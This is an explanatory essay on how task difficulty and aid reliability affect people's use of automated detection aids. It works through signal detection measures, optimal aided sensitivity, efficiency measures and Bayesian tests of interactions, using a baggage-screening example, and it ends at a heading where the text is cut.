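# How task difficulty and aid reliability affect people's use of automated detection aids

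## What a detection aid does and how performance with it is measured

An automated detection aid examines a case, gives a judgment on it (usually "signal" or "no signal") and leaves the decision to a person. The signal is whatever that person is looking for, such as a weapon in a bag, a tumour on a scan or a fault in a power plant. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have analysed such aids since at least the 1980s. They ask how much better people decide with an aid than without one, and how much better people could decide if they used it well.

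In airport baggage screening, for example, the screener is the operator, the person who makes the final decision. For each bag, the aid first displays a label, "knife" or "no knife". The screener then looks at the X-ray image, accepts or overrules the label, and pulls the bag aside or lets it through. The aid is good but makes mistakes, and so does the screener. Participants in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* did a laboratory version of this job.

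### Four outcomes and a cutoff

Leave the aid out for a moment. A bag either holds a knife or doesn't, and the screener either answers "knife" or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Here they are for 1,000 bags, half of them with a knife inside:

| | Screener answers "knife" | Screener answers "no knife" |
|---|---|---|
| 500 bags with a knife | 410 hits | 90 misses |
| 500 bags without a knife | 70 false alarms | 430 correct rejections |

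The hit rate is 410 out of 500, or 0.82, and the false alarm rate is 70 out of 500, or 0.14. These two rates describe the performance completely, because subtracting each from 1 gives the miss rate and the correct rejection rate. The bags are invented, but the rates come from *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017). They are the average unaided rates of adults who judged whether orange or blue dominated in speckled images, with orange counting as the signal.

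Signal detection theory, the standard account of such judgments, explains the errors by assuming that each bag gives the screener some amount of evidence for a knife, roughly how knife-like the most suspicious shape in the image looks. Bags with knives give more evidence on average, but a knife seen edge-on may give very little, and a harmless bag with an umbrella and some cutlery may give a lot. The evidence from many bags forms two bell curves, one for signals and one for noise (the cases without a signal). The curves overlap, and no screener can be sure about a bag whose evidence falls in the overlap.

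The screener still has to answer, and calls "knife" only when the evidence exceeds a certain amount, known as the cutoff or response criterion. The hit rate is the share of the signal curve above the cutoff, and the false alarm rate is the share of the noise curve above it. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example where both curves have a standard deviation of 1 and the signal curve sits 2 units to the right of the noise curve. With the cutoff half a unit above the noise average, the hit rate is 93% and the false alarm rate is 31%. Raising the cutoff to 1 unit lowers them to 84% and 16%, and raising it to 2 units lowers them to 50% and 2%.

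Each of those moves either raises both hits and false alarms or lowers both. Getting more hits and fewer false alarms together requires moving the two curves further apart, which a sharper image, better training, or a second source of information such as an aid can do.

### Why percent correct misleads

The percentage of bags judged correctly, the most obvious score for a screener, depends on both sensitivity, which is how far apart the curves lie, and bias, which is where the cutoff sits. If half the bags hold knives, the three cutoffs just described give 81%, 84% and 74% correct, even though the screener's ability to tell knives from umbrellas is the same in each case.

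Percent correct is even more misleading when prevalence, the share of cases that contain a signal, is low. Suppose that 1 bag in 50 holds a knife, which is far more than any real airport would see. A screener who waves every bag through never finds a knife but is right 98% of the time. A screener who catches 84% of knives and wrongly flags 16% of the other bags is right only 84% of the time.

Radiologists faced a version of this problem before the theory existed. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that Garland told the Radiological Society of North America in 1949 that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. The profession found this disturbing and could not explain it. Part of the reason was that radiologists used different cutoffs, so two of them could see equally well and still disagree about who was ill. The practical reason for measuring sensitivity and bias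 separately is that differing cutoffs and poor eyesight need different remedies.

Two formulas do so:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard normal curve with that proportion of the area to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two evidence curves in standard-deviation units. A d′ of 0 means chance performance, and Bartlett and McCarley describe a d′ of 5 as near perfect. The bias measure c gives the position of the cutoff relative to the point where the two curves cross. A c of 0 means no bias, a negative value means a bias towards answering "signal", and a positive value means a bias against it.

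For the screener in the table, z(0.82) is 0.92 and z(0.14) is −1.08. Subtracting the second from the first gives d′ = 0.92 + 1.08, or about 2.0. Adding them gives −0.16, and multiplying that sum by −½ gives c = 0.08. The screener's cutoff is very slightly on the cautious side of neutral.

A hit rate of exactly 1 or a false alarm rate of exactly 0 has no finite z. This matters for research on aids because people with a good aid sometimes make no errors of one kind in a short session. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the number of trials of each type. Fifty hits in 50 signal trials then become 50.5 out of 51, or 0.99, with a z of 2.33. Bartlett and McCarley corrected their data this way.

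The other complication, which is harder to fix, is that d′ is independent of bias only if both evidence curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov note that these assumptions can't be tested with yes-or-no answers alone, and that equal width is especially doubtful. An aid's label may well lead an operator to move the cutoff, and if the curves differ in width, that move can by itself raise or lower d′ slightly. So small differences in d′ between conditions deserve some suspicion, though large ones are less of a worry.

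### The aid as a second detector

The aid faces the same problem as the screener. It computes a quantity from the image or another sensor and compares it with a preset cutoff. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) treat aided work as the joint performance of two detectors, each with a sensitivity and a cutoff. They add that the two must not agree perfectly, or one would be redundant. An aid that errs on exactly the same bags as the screener adds nothing, however accurate it is.

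Engineers and experimenters usually describe an aid by its reliability, the percentage of cases it judges correctly. This measure has the same faults as percent correct. An aid that always displayed "no knife" would be 98% reliable at the airport with 1 knife in 50 bags. But if the aid's cutoff is unbiased, it is right equally often on signals and on noise, and reliability converts directly into sensitivity. An unbiased aid that is 93% correct has a hit rate of 0.93 and a false alarm rate of 0.07, so its d′ is 1.48 + 1.48, or about 3. Bartlett and McCarley set their aid's sensitivity first. They drew its evidence from two normal curves centred 3 apart, at −1.5 and 1.5, put the cutoff at 0, and got an aid that was right 93% of the time. The same conversion gives an unbiased aid a d′ of about 0.5 if it is 60% reliable, 2.1 if it is 85% reliable and 3.5 if it is 96% reliable.

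Even a very sensitive aid can look bad to its operator when signals are rare. If the 93% aid checks 10,000 bags, 100 of which hold a knife, it flags 93 of the bags with knives and 693 (7%) of the 9,900 harmless ones. Fewer than one in eight flagged bags contains a knife. Someone who opens those bags all day will probably come to think poorly of the aid, although it is just as sensitive as it was when half the bags held knives.

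Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper that set much of this field's vocabulary, listed false alarms of this kind among the common causes of disuse, which is the neglect or underuse of automation. They blamed designers who set an alarm's cutoff without considering how rare the condition is. Misuse is overreliance on automation. More precisely, for detection aids, disuse means giving the aid's judgments too little weight, and misuse means giving them too much.

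Deciding whether an operator uses an aid too little requires a standard, because overruling an aid is often the right thing to do. Suppose the screener with a d′ of 2 works beside the 93% aid, half the bags hold knives, and the two make their errors independently. When they disagree, the aid is right a little over 70% of the time, and the screener is right the rest of the time. Disuse therefore can't be identified from one overruled label. It can be identified only over many cases, when an operator's results fall below what the right weighting of the two judgments would have produced.

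Task difficulty is how hard the task is without the aid. The operator's unaided d′ measures it, and a lower d′ means a harder task. By this definition, a faint tumour may be a hard case for a trainee and an easy one for a specialist. Gain is aided d′ minus unaided d′. In Bartlett and McCarley's first experiment, the average gain was 0.48, a clear improvement, but people's aided d′ was still below the aid's own d′ of 3. Gain can also be negative. Bartlett and McCarley cite work by Alberdi and colleagues as evidence that people sometimes do worse with an aid than without one.

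### The claim about gain and efficiency

The analysis of aided detection in these terms goes back to *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985), which considered flight decks, automated factories and power-plant control rooms where an automated subsystem alerts a human monitor. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Sorkin and Woods showed that the human and the automation together may outperform the human alone only when the automation's false alarm rate is fairly low. In the same year, Robinson and Sorkin proposed the contingent cutoff strategy for using a yes-or-no aid, in which the operator adopts a lower cutoff after the aid's "signal" and a higher one after its "no signal". Later experiments found that people shift their cutoffs in the right direction but not far enough, a pattern that *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided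 Signal Detection* (2022) describes as "sluggish".

McCarley, Bartlett and colleagues then studied how far people fall short, and under what conditions. They claim that the gain from an aid rises as the task gets harder and as the aid gets more reliable, but that efficiency falls under the same conditions. Efficiency is how close the operator comes to the highest sensitivity reachable with that aid.

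*Leaving money on the table* (2025) provides the most direct support for the second part. Its 127 participants were divided into groups that differed in task difficulty and aid reliability. Aided performance was below the optimum throughout, and furthest below with the most reliable aid and with the hardest task.

A harder task leaves more room for an aid to improve performance. By an approximation in the paper's supplement, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an aid with a d′ of 3 can raise an operator's d′ from 2 unaided to about 3.35, a possible gain of 1.35, and from 1 unaided to about 3.02, a possible gain of 2.02. These figures apply when the aid's cutoff is set to maximize aided performance. An operator who ignored the aid would gain nothing at any level of difficulty, so experiments are needed to show whether actual gains grow along with possible ones.

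An operator can gain a lot from an aid and still use it inefficiently, because gain is measured from what the operator achieves alone, while efficiency compares the result with the best that the operator and the aid could achieve together. When the task is hard and the aid is reliable, those two levels are far apart, so an operator who covers only part of the difference improves a great deal but still ends up well short of the best possible result.

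## The best performance an aid makes possible

The best performance an operator can reach with an aid depends on the operator's own d′ and on how often the aid is right about signals and about noise. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* uses these values to derive the optimal aided sensitivity. The method assumes that the operator uses the contingent cutoff strategy, and it finds the best pair of cutoffs, one for after the aid responds "signal" and one for after it responds "no signal". The result is a standard to compare people's actual performance with, though they usually move their cutoffs less than is optimal.

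### Two cutoffs for two answers

Suppose the screener with a d′ of 2 uses the 93% aid to check 1,000 bags, half of which contain a knife. The aid is unbiased, so it displays "knife" for 465 of the 500 bags with knives and for 35 of the 500 harmless ones. That makes 500 bags labeled "knife", of which 465 contain one, so the probability p that a bag contains a knife is 0.93 when the aid displays "knife". When it displays "no knife", p is 0.07.

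Without the aid, p would be 0.5, and the best cutoff would lie where the signal and noise curves cross, because evidence at that point is equally likely to come from either kind of bag. The label upsets this balance. The best cutoff moves to the point where the screener's own evidence exactly offsets what the label has already shown:

β = (1 − p) / p

Here β (beta) is the likelihood ratio at the cutoff, or how many times more likely the evidence there is under a signal than under noise. When the aid labels a bag "knife", β is 0.07/0.93, or about 1/13, so the screener should accept the label unless the evidence is more than about 13 times as likely for a harmless bag as for one with a knife. When the label is "no knife", β is about 13, so the screener should overrule it only if the evidence is more than about 13 times as likely for a bag with a knife as for a harmless one.

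The next step turns this ratio into a position on the evidence scale. With two normal curves of equal width, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio changes in a straight line as the evidence moves away from the crossing point, and the slope of that line is d′. So the cutoff, in standard deviations from the crossing point, is

c = ln(β) / d′

The logarithm of 0.07/0.93 is −2.59. Dividing by a d′ of 2 gives a cutoff of −1.29 after the label "knife" and, by symmetry, +1.29 after "no knife". For a screener with a d′ of 1, the cutoffs are −2.59 and +2.59, so a screener who sees poorly should require far more extreme evidence before overriding the same label.

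The aided hit rate mixes the knives that the aid caught with the knives that it missed, and the aided false alarm rate mixes the harmless bags in the same way:

aided hit rate = H × Φ(d′/2 − c₊) + (1 − H) × Φ(d′/2 − c₋)

aided false alarm rate = F × Φ(−d′/2 − c₊) + (1 − F) × Φ(−d′/2 − c₋)

aided d′ = z(aided hit rate) − z(aided false alarm rate)

H and F are the aid's own hit and false alarm rates, d′ is the operator's unaided sensitivity, and c₊ and c₋ are the cutoffs after the aid responds "signal" and "no signal". Φ reverses z by turning a point on the curve back into a proportion.

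In the example, the screener confirms 98.9% of the 465 knives that the aid caught (460) and finds 38.5% of the 35 that it missed (13). That is 473 hits out of 500, a rate of 0.947. The false alarm rate is 0.053. The z values of these two rates are 1.615 and −1.615, so the optimal aided d′ is 3.23, higher than the screener's 2 and the aid's 2.95.

The aid mislabels 70 of the 1,000 bags. The screener corrects 27 of these errors but makes 10 correct labels wrong, which leaves 53 errors. At the best cutoffs, the screener with a d′ of 1 overrules the aid only about twice in 1,000 bags and is wrong in nearly half of those cases, so the optimal aided d′ is 2.96, practically the same as the aid's own.

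Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, treat this d′ as an effective sensitivity, meaning the d′ of a single detector that would perform as well as the operator and aid together. It isn't literally the distance between the centres of two evidence curves, because an operator who switches between two cutoffs no longer has a single pair of curves.

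The formula for β also treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Meyer and Kuchar give a more general version, which multiplies β by a ratio that reflects how bad each error is. In their example, the operator and the aid both have a d′ of 1, half of all cases are signals, the aid is biased towards giving alerts, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. The best unaided cutoff is −0.69. With the aid, it is −1.32 after an alert and 0.31 without one. Making false alarms less serious lowers both cutoffs by the same amount, and making signals rarer raises both by the same amount. Neither changes the distance between the two cutoffs, which on the scale of ln(β) depends only on how diagnostic the aid is.

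### An operator who always responds in the same way

Suppose a screener always lowers the cutoff by 0.647 after "knife" and raises it by 0.647 after "no knife", regardless of how good the aid is or how hard the bags are. For a screener with a d′ of 2 and a 93% aid, this is half the best shift, so the screener uses the aid but gives it too little weight.

The table applies the formulas to this screener, assuming that half of the bags contain knives and that the aid is unbiased. Three of the reliabilities, 60%, 85% and 96%, are those of the aids in Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*. The d′ values are calculated, and efficiency is the screener's aided d′ as a percentage of the optimal d′.

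| Unaided d′ | Aid reliability | Aid's own d′ | Best shift | Aided d′ with a shift of 0.647 | Optimal aided d′ | Gain | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.20 | 1.87 | 2.04 | −0.13 | 92% |
| 2 | 85% | 2.07 | 0.87 | 2.60 | 2.64 | 0.60 | 99% |
| 2 | 93% | 2.95 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 3.23 | 0.93 | 91% |
| 2 | 96% | 3.50 | 1.59 | 3.07 | 3.66 | 1.07 | 84% |
| 1 | 93% | 2.95 | 2.59 | 2.02 | 2.96 | 1.02 | 68% |

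Going from the 85% aid to the 96% aid raises the gain from 0.60 to 1.07 but lowers efficiency from 99% to 84%. The harder task has the same effect. With the 93% aid, it raises the gain slightly, from 0.93 to 1.02, and lowers efficiency from 91% to 68%. The screener responds to the aid in exactly the same way in every row, so the lower efficiency doesn't mean the screener has become more suspicious of the aid or worse at using it. Efficiency falls because the best response grows from a shift of 0.87 to one of 2.59, and the screener's fixed response falls increasingly short of it.

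The shortfall on the hard task is easier to see in terms of accuracy. Alone, the screener with a d′ of 1 is right about 69% of the time. With the aid, this rises to 84%, which cuts errors roughly in half and would look like a success in a before-and-after comparison. But the aid alone is right 93% of the time. Per 1,000 bags, the aided screener makes 156 errors and the aid alone makes 70.

The 60% row differs from the rest because it shows overuse. Such a weak aid justifies a shift of only 0.20, but the screener's shift is more than three times that, which makes performance worse than it would be without the aid. An efficiency of 92% looks high, but a screener who ignored the aid completely would keep a d′ of 2 and score 98%. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis from Flinders University, notes the same effect. As an aid's reliability falls, the best strategy gets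 closer to ignoring it, so people can look nearly optimal with a poor aid without using it skilfully.

### A fixed shift or a fixed fraction

An operator might also underuse an aid by always shifting half the optimal distance. This operator still correctly shifts more for better aids and harder tasks. With the 93% aid, the shift is 0.647 when unaided d′ is 2 and 1.29 when it is 1.

On the easier task, both operators have an aided d′ of 2.93. On the harder one, the operator who goes half the distance reaches 2.69, while the one with the fixed shift reaches 2.02. The operator who goes half the distance achieves 91% of the optimum on both tasks. On a still harder task, with an unaided d′ of 0.5, this operator would achieve 99% of the optimum and the one with the fixed shift 53%.

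These two habits are hard to tell apart in experiments that vary only the aid's reliability. An operator with an unaided d′ of 2 who makes half the right adjustment has an efficiency of 94% with the 85% aid, 91% with the 93% aid and 89% with the 96% aid. This decline is gentler than the one in the table, but real data are noisy enough to blur the difference. Varying the task's difficulty separates the habits much better. If efficiency falls substantially as the task gets harder, operators must be failing to adjust to their own weakness rather than making a constant fraction of the right adjustment.

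This is why the difficulty finding in *Leaving money on the table* deserves at least as much attention as the reliability finding. A fixed shift would produce such a shortfall on the hardest task, but a fixed fraction would not. The calculation shows that efficiency can fall without people becoming less trusting. It doesn't prove that people use a fixed shift, because people who trusted the aid less on hard tasks would show the same pattern more strongly.

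### A formula for the optimum, and a higher limit

Meyer and Kuchar wanted something that a designer could work out on a pocket calculator. They computed the best combined sensitivity for many pairs of operator and aid, trying different cutoffs for the aid until they found the one that served the pair best, and then fitted a formula to the results:

optimal aided d′ ≈ √(d′H² + d′A² − 0.3 × d′H × d′A)

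Here d′H is the human's d′ and d′A is the aid's. The formula accounts for 99.7% of the variance in the computed values. With the 93% aid, it gives 3.31 for an unaided d′ of 2, compared with 3.23 from the step-by-step calculation, and 2.97 for an unaided d′ of 1, compared with 2.96.

The formula fails for weak aids. When the aid's d′ is less than 0.3 times the operator's, the subtracted term exceeds d′A² and the formula gives a value below the operator's unaided d′. For the 60% aid, it gives 1.99, but the optimum can't be lower than the unaided value of 2, because the operator can always ignore the aid. The full calculation gives 2.04 and is the better choice for studying weak aids.

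Without the subtracted term, the formula becomes a higher limit:

√(d′H² + d′A²)

An operator can reach this limit only if the aid displays graded evidence, meaning its estimate of how likely a signal is. With a yes-or-no label, "Knife" looks the same on the screen whether the aid's evidence barely crossed its cutoff or went far beyond it, so the screener can't give less weight to the label when the evidence is weak. For a screener with a d′ of 2 using the 93% aid, the limit is a d′ of 3.57 with graded evidence and 3.23 with only the label. For a screener with a d′ of 1, the limits are 3.12 and 2.96.

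In the optimal weighting model, as Bartlett and McCarley describe it in their 2017 benchmarking paper, the operator forms a weighted sum of their own estimate and the aid's, with weights w₁ and w₂. The signal and noise averages of that sum differ by w₁d′H + w₂d′A, and its standard deviation is √(w₁² + w₂²). The combined d′ is that difference divided by the standard deviation. It is highest when each weight is proportional to the sensitivity of its source, and it then equals √(d′H² + d′A²).

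Equal weights, which may feel fairer, give a combined d′ of (d′H + d′A)/√2. For the screener with a d′ of 2, this is 3.50, only slightly below the best possible. But when the aid is much better than the person, equal weighting makes the pair worse than the aid alone. For the screener with a d′ of 1, the combined d′ is 2.79, compared with 2.95 for the aid alone.

### How wrong weights cancel the benefit

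The same can happen with yes-or-no aids, which is the main warning of Meyer and Kuchar's paper. They measure trust by dividing the distance between the operator's two cutoffs by the optimal distance. At a ratio of 0, the operator ignores the aid, and at a ratio of 1, the operator and aid together perform as well as they can. As the ratio grows very large, the operator just repeats the aid's answers.

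The 93% aid leaves screeners little room for error. A screener with a d′ of 2 has to make about 52% of the best shift to match the aid. The fixed shift of 0.647 is 50% of the best shift, so the table shows a d′ of 2.93 for the team and 2.95 for the aid. A screener with a d′ of 1 has to make about 86% of the best shift to match the aid, and even perfect weighting would improve on the aid's d′ by only about 0.005, which no experiment could detect.

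When an aid is much better than the operator, giving it too little weight hurts performance more than giving it too much, because too much weight only brings performance back to the aid's own level. When the aid is much worse than the operator, giving it too much weight is the more harmful error, and distrusting it hardly lowers performance.

Meyer and Kuchar conclude that combining a human and an aid helps most when the two are about equally sensitive. If each has a d′ of 1, they can reach about 1.30 together. If the operator has a d′ of 1, the best combined d′ is about 2.06 with an aid whose d′ is 2, and about 1.08 with one whose d′ is 0.5. The benefit here is the gain over the better of the two working alone, which shrinks once the aid is much more sensitive than the operator. The claim that aids help most on hard tasks refers instead to the possible gain over the operator alone, which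 grows as the task gets harder. The gain over the operator matters to a hospital that has to keep a doctor in charge, while the gain over the better of the two matters to one deciding whether the doctor should look at every scan.

Meyer and Kuchar mention that an aid that adds little to detection may still reduce the effort of monitoring or keep an operator informed about the state of a system. They add that anyone who installs an aid for such a reason should be able to specify the benefit.

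### When the aid changes how the operator looks

All of these calculations use the operator's unaided d′ after both "signal" and "no signal", so they assume that the label changes screeners' cutoff but not their sensitivity. Meyer and Kuchar state this assumption but also cite evidence that casts doubt on it. Papastavrou and Lehto (1995) reported data suggesting that people's sensitivity may differ depending on whether an alert is present. One possible reason is that people look more carefully after an alert. In a 1974 experiment by Ingleby, participants listened for a sound with the help of a visual cue. When the cue was highly valid, they seemed to pay less attention to the sound, although the sound alone was still easier to detect than the cue.

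More recent modelling also suggests that a highly reliable aid does more than move a cutoff. *Automated decision aids* fits people's choices and response times with a model in which evidence accumulates until it triggers an answer. Participants mostly treated the aid's answer as advice when it was right 75% of the time, but when it was right 95% of the time, its answer fed directly into the accumulating evidence.

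These effects can raise or lower performance. The calculated optimum is a ceiling only if the operator sees equally well with and without the aid. An operator who looks harder after an alert could in principle beat it, while one who stops looking will fall below it even with perfect cutoffs. In the data, that inattention would look like bad weighting. I don't expect this to overturn the large differences in the table, but it makes small departures from the optimum hard to interpret.

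### When the operator and the aid make the same mistakes

The most important assumption is that the operator and the aid err independently. Among bags with knives, and likewise among harmless ones, the screener must be equally likely to err whether the aid is right or wrong. In the worked example, the screener can improve on the aid only by correcting its labels on the 70 bags it gets wrong. A screener with a d′ of 2 whose errors are independent would judge 84% of those bags correctly without help, or about 59 of them. But a knife seen edge-on may well fool both the screener and the aid. If the screener could judge only half of those 70 bags correctly, the best possible result would fall towards the aid's own.

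For an aid that shares graded evidence, a standard formula gives the size of the loss. If the random errors in the two sources of evidence have a correlation of ρ (rho), the limit becomes

√[(d′H² + d′A² − 2ρ × d′H × d′A) / (1 − ρ²)]

With no correlation, this gives the earlier limit of 3.57 for the screener with a d′ of 2 and the 93% aid. A correlation of 0.3 lowers the limit to 3.17, and one of 0.5 lowers it to 3.01, only slightly above the aid's 2.95. The same holds for larger groups. Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, showed that the performance of an ideal group of detectors depends on how many there are, how sensitive each one is and how strongly their observations correlate.

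In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays* (Elvers and Elrif, 1997), participants monitored a system for abnormal states alongside an automated alarm while also doing a tracking task. The information available to the person and the alarm was dependent, partially independent or fully independent. The more dependent it was, the lower their combined sensitivity. The alarm's benefits didn't always outweigh its drawbacks, especially in the more dependent conditions, which Elvers and Elrif thought were probably closer to real life.

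A baggage aid and a screener usually work from the same X-ray image, as do a medical aid and a radiologist, so whatever hides a knife or tumour from one can hide it from the other. Meyer and Kuchar accept that their estimates of the maximum benefit are probably too high for this reason. An analyst who applies the formula that assumes independence to such a pair sets the standard too high, and may blame the operator for missing a level that nobody could have reached.

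Many laboratory experiments avoid the problem by design. The aid in Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 experiments did not analyse the speckled image, so a misleading pattern of dots could fool the participant but had no effect on the aid. The independent optimum is the right standard for data like these. But such an aid is more useful to the person than most real aids would be.

In a 2022 experiment, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Duncan-Reid and McCarley tested whether correlated information changes how well people use an aid. Participants did a signal detection task with numbers as the evidence, both with and without an aid. Their observations were correlated with the aid's in one group but not in the other. A model based on the contingent cutoff strategy described performance accurately in both groups, and the correlation had no effect on overall efficiency.

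This result is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to apply laboratory findings about efficiency to aids that share the operator's information. However, it is a single null result from a task in which people read numbers instead of searching images. An operator can also be just as efficient with a correlated aid as with an independent one and still gain less from it, because the correlated aid makes less improvement possible.

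## How efficiency is measured and tested with Bayesian statistics

The table for the fixed-shift screener scored efficiency as a ratio, the aided d′ divided by the optimal d′. Two other measures are just as defensible, and the three don't always agree about who uses an aid well:

shortfall = optimal aided d′ − observed aided d′

ratio = observed aided d′ / optimal aided d′

share of the available gain = (observed aided d′ − unaided d′) / (optimal aided d′ − unaided d′)

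Here are all three for that screener, who always moves the cutoff by 0.647:

| Unaided d′ | Aid reliability | Shortfall | Ratio | Share of the available gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0.17 | 92% | −316% |
| 2 | 85% | 0.04 | 99% | 94% |
| 2 | 93% | 0.30 | 91% | 75% |
| 2 | 96% | 0.59 | 84% | 64% |
| 1 | 93% | 0.94 | 68% | 52% |

The measures give the same ranking in the lower four rows. They differ for the 60% aid, where the shortfall and the ratio look fairly good but the share looks absurd. The available gain with that aid is only 0.04, so the share has a very small denominator. A chance change of 0.1 in the screener's measured d′ would move the share by about 250 percentage points with the 60% aid and by 8 points with the 93% aid.

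The share has one advantage over the ratio: an operator who ignores the aid always scores 0%. That operator's ratio depends on how reliable the aid is. A screener with a d′ of 2 who never looks at the label has a ratio of 98% with the 60% aid, 62% with the 93% aid and 55% with the 96% aid.

The three measures can lead to different conclusions about whether a harder task makes people less efficient. For the operator who always shifts half the optimal distance with the 93% aid, a drop in unaided d′ from 2 to 1 shrinks the shortfall slightly, from 0.30 to 0.26, leaves the ratio at 91%, and raises the share from 75% to 87%. Bartlett and McCarley used the shortfall, subtracting observed d′ from the d′ that each model of aid use predicted. The shortfall stays in d′ units and never requires dividing by a tiny number, so it is probably the safest of the three, provided the gain is reported with it.

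### From prior to posterior

All three measures come from a limited number of people and trials, so each is uncertain. Bayesian estimation expresses that uncertainty as probabilities. It starts with a prior, the probability of each possible value before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior, the probability of each value afterwards. The update shifts probability toward values that predict the data well.

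Suppose a screener's hit rate can only be 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, each with a prior probability of one third, and the screener finds 8 of 10 knives. The probability of that result is 23% if the hit rate is 0.7, 30% if it is 0.8 and 19% if it is 0.9. Multiplying each figure by its prior and rescaling the products to add up to 1 gives posterior probabilities of 32% for 0.7, 41% for 0.8 and 27% for 0.9. Ten bags are too few to distinguish the three rates well. If the screener instead finds 80 of 100 knives, the same calculation gives 7%, 92% and 1%.

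A real analysis has too many unknowns to list every combination of values, so Markov chain Monte Carlo samples combinations instead. A chain is a computer-generated sequence of steps through the possible values, with rules that make it visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. If the chain is long enough, the values it visits approximate the posterior.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017) ran four chains for each estimate. They discarded the first 10,000 steps of each chain, which may still reflect its starting point, and then ran 100,000 more. Because successive steps resemble each other, they kept every fourth one, which left 100,000 samples across the four chains. They checked that the chains gave similar results using a statistic that compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. Their priors were vague. The prior for an average was a normal distribution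 centred on 0, with a spread they give as 10⁶, which made it practically flat over any d′ a person could have.

The posterior is easy to summarize from its samples. The 95% highest density interval, or HDI, is the range that holds 95% of the posterior and in which every value is more probable than any value outside. In Bartlett and McCarley's first experiment, for instance, the average gain of 0.48 had a 95% HDI from 0.20 to 0.75. The share of the posterior on each side of 0 is the share of samples there. Bartlett and McCarley call a difference "credible" if its 95% HDI excludes 0, and "decisive" if more than 99% of the posterior lies on one side of 0.

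The label "decisive" sounds stronger than the evidence it describes. If the posterior is symmetrical and bell-shaped, a 95% HDI that just excludes 0 already means that 97.5% of the probability is on one side of 0. The centre of that posterior is 1.96 standard deviations from 0, compared with 2.33 for a barely decisive result. The share of the probability on each side of 0 is more informative than either label.

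### Testing for an interaction with a Bayes factor

Estimation shows how large a difference probably is. A separate question is whether the data call for a difference at all, and the usual Bayesian tool for that is the Bayes factor, the number of times more likely the data are under one model than under another. It converts the odds before the data into the odds after them:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

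An experiment might have four groups, one for each combination of task difficulty (easy or hard) and aid reliability (good or poor). The analyst measures each person's shortfall and compares five models. In the first, neither factor matters. In the second, only reliability matters, and in the third, only difficulty does. In the fourth, both matter and their effects add up. The fifth adds an interaction, so that a better aid may increase the shortfall more on the hard task than on the easy one. Only comparing the fifth model with the fourth isolates the interaction.

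The strength of evidence for an interaction depends on which models the analyst compares. In *A Tutorial on Conducting and Interpreting a Bayesian ANOVA in JASP*, van den Bergh, van Doorn and colleagues (2020) reanalysed how long 85 people took to switch off a robot that did or didn't object, and that had chatted with them in a social or a functional way. (ANOVA, analysis of variance, is the standard method for experiments with several factors, and JASP is a free statistics program.) Each of the five models started with a probability of 20%. After the data were taken into account, the model with only the robot's objection had a probability of 54%, the one with both factors and their interaction had 30%, and the one with both factors but no interaction had 15%. Adding the interaction to the two-factor model therefore made it about twice as probable, but still less probable than the model with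 only the objection. Van den Bergh and colleagues concluded that the data weren't informative enough to draw a firm conclusion about the interaction.

A significance test instead assumes that the interaction is zero and calculates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one. That probability is the p-value, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant. A high p-value can come from an experiment that found good evidence of no effect or from one that was too noisy to detect an effect, and readers can't tell which from the p-value alone.

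Two invented experiments both give a p-value of 0.80 for the interaction, but they differ in how strongly they support its absence. The first estimates the interaction at 0.02 d′ units with a standard error of 0.08, and the second at 0.10 with a standard error of 0.40. If interactions, when present, are typically about 0.5 d′ units in size, the first result favours "no interaction" by about 6 to 1, while the second favours it by only 1.6 to 1, which is very weak evidence. Being able to support the absence of an effect is one of the main attractions of Bayesian statistics. *Bayesian analysis of factorial designs* (2017) presents the method as a way to state graded evidence both for effects and for invariances.

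The Bayes factor depends heavily on the assumption that an interaction typically has a size of about 0.5, though, because it compares zero with a spread of alternatives set by the prior. The next table uses a single result, an estimated interaction of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.20 (p = 0.13), and varies only the standard deviation of a normal prior centred on 0.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Posterior mean | 95% HDI | Bayes factor |
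|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.26 | −0.11 to 0.62 | about 1 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.30 | −0.09 to 0.69 | 8 to 1 for no interaction |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | −0.09 to 0.69 | 1,600 to 1 for no interaction |

The estimate hardly moves, but the Bayes factor goes from neutral to overwhelmingly favoring no interaction. This happens because a model's score is its average success in predicting the data over all the values its prior allows. *Chapter 15 Bayes factors*, from an online statistics textbook, contrasts this with scoring a model at its single best-fitting value. A model whose prior allows for an interaction of 900 d′ units predicts the data very poorly, so the Bayes factor favors the model with no interaction. The vague priors would therefore be a bad choice for testing an average, even though they are harmless for estimating one.

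Most analysts use a default prior for the size of the effect. For comparing two averages, the manual *Using the ‘BayesFactor’ package, version 0.9.2+* describes an alternative hypothesis in which the effect, measured in standard deviations, follows a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 0.71. This distribution is a bell-like curve with long tails, and half of its probability lies between −0.71 and 0.71. The default is reasonable for psychology in general, but whether it suits the use of detection aids is a matter of judgment. A result is unconvincing if it reverses under a slightly narrower or wider prior.

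### An interaction can depend on the scale

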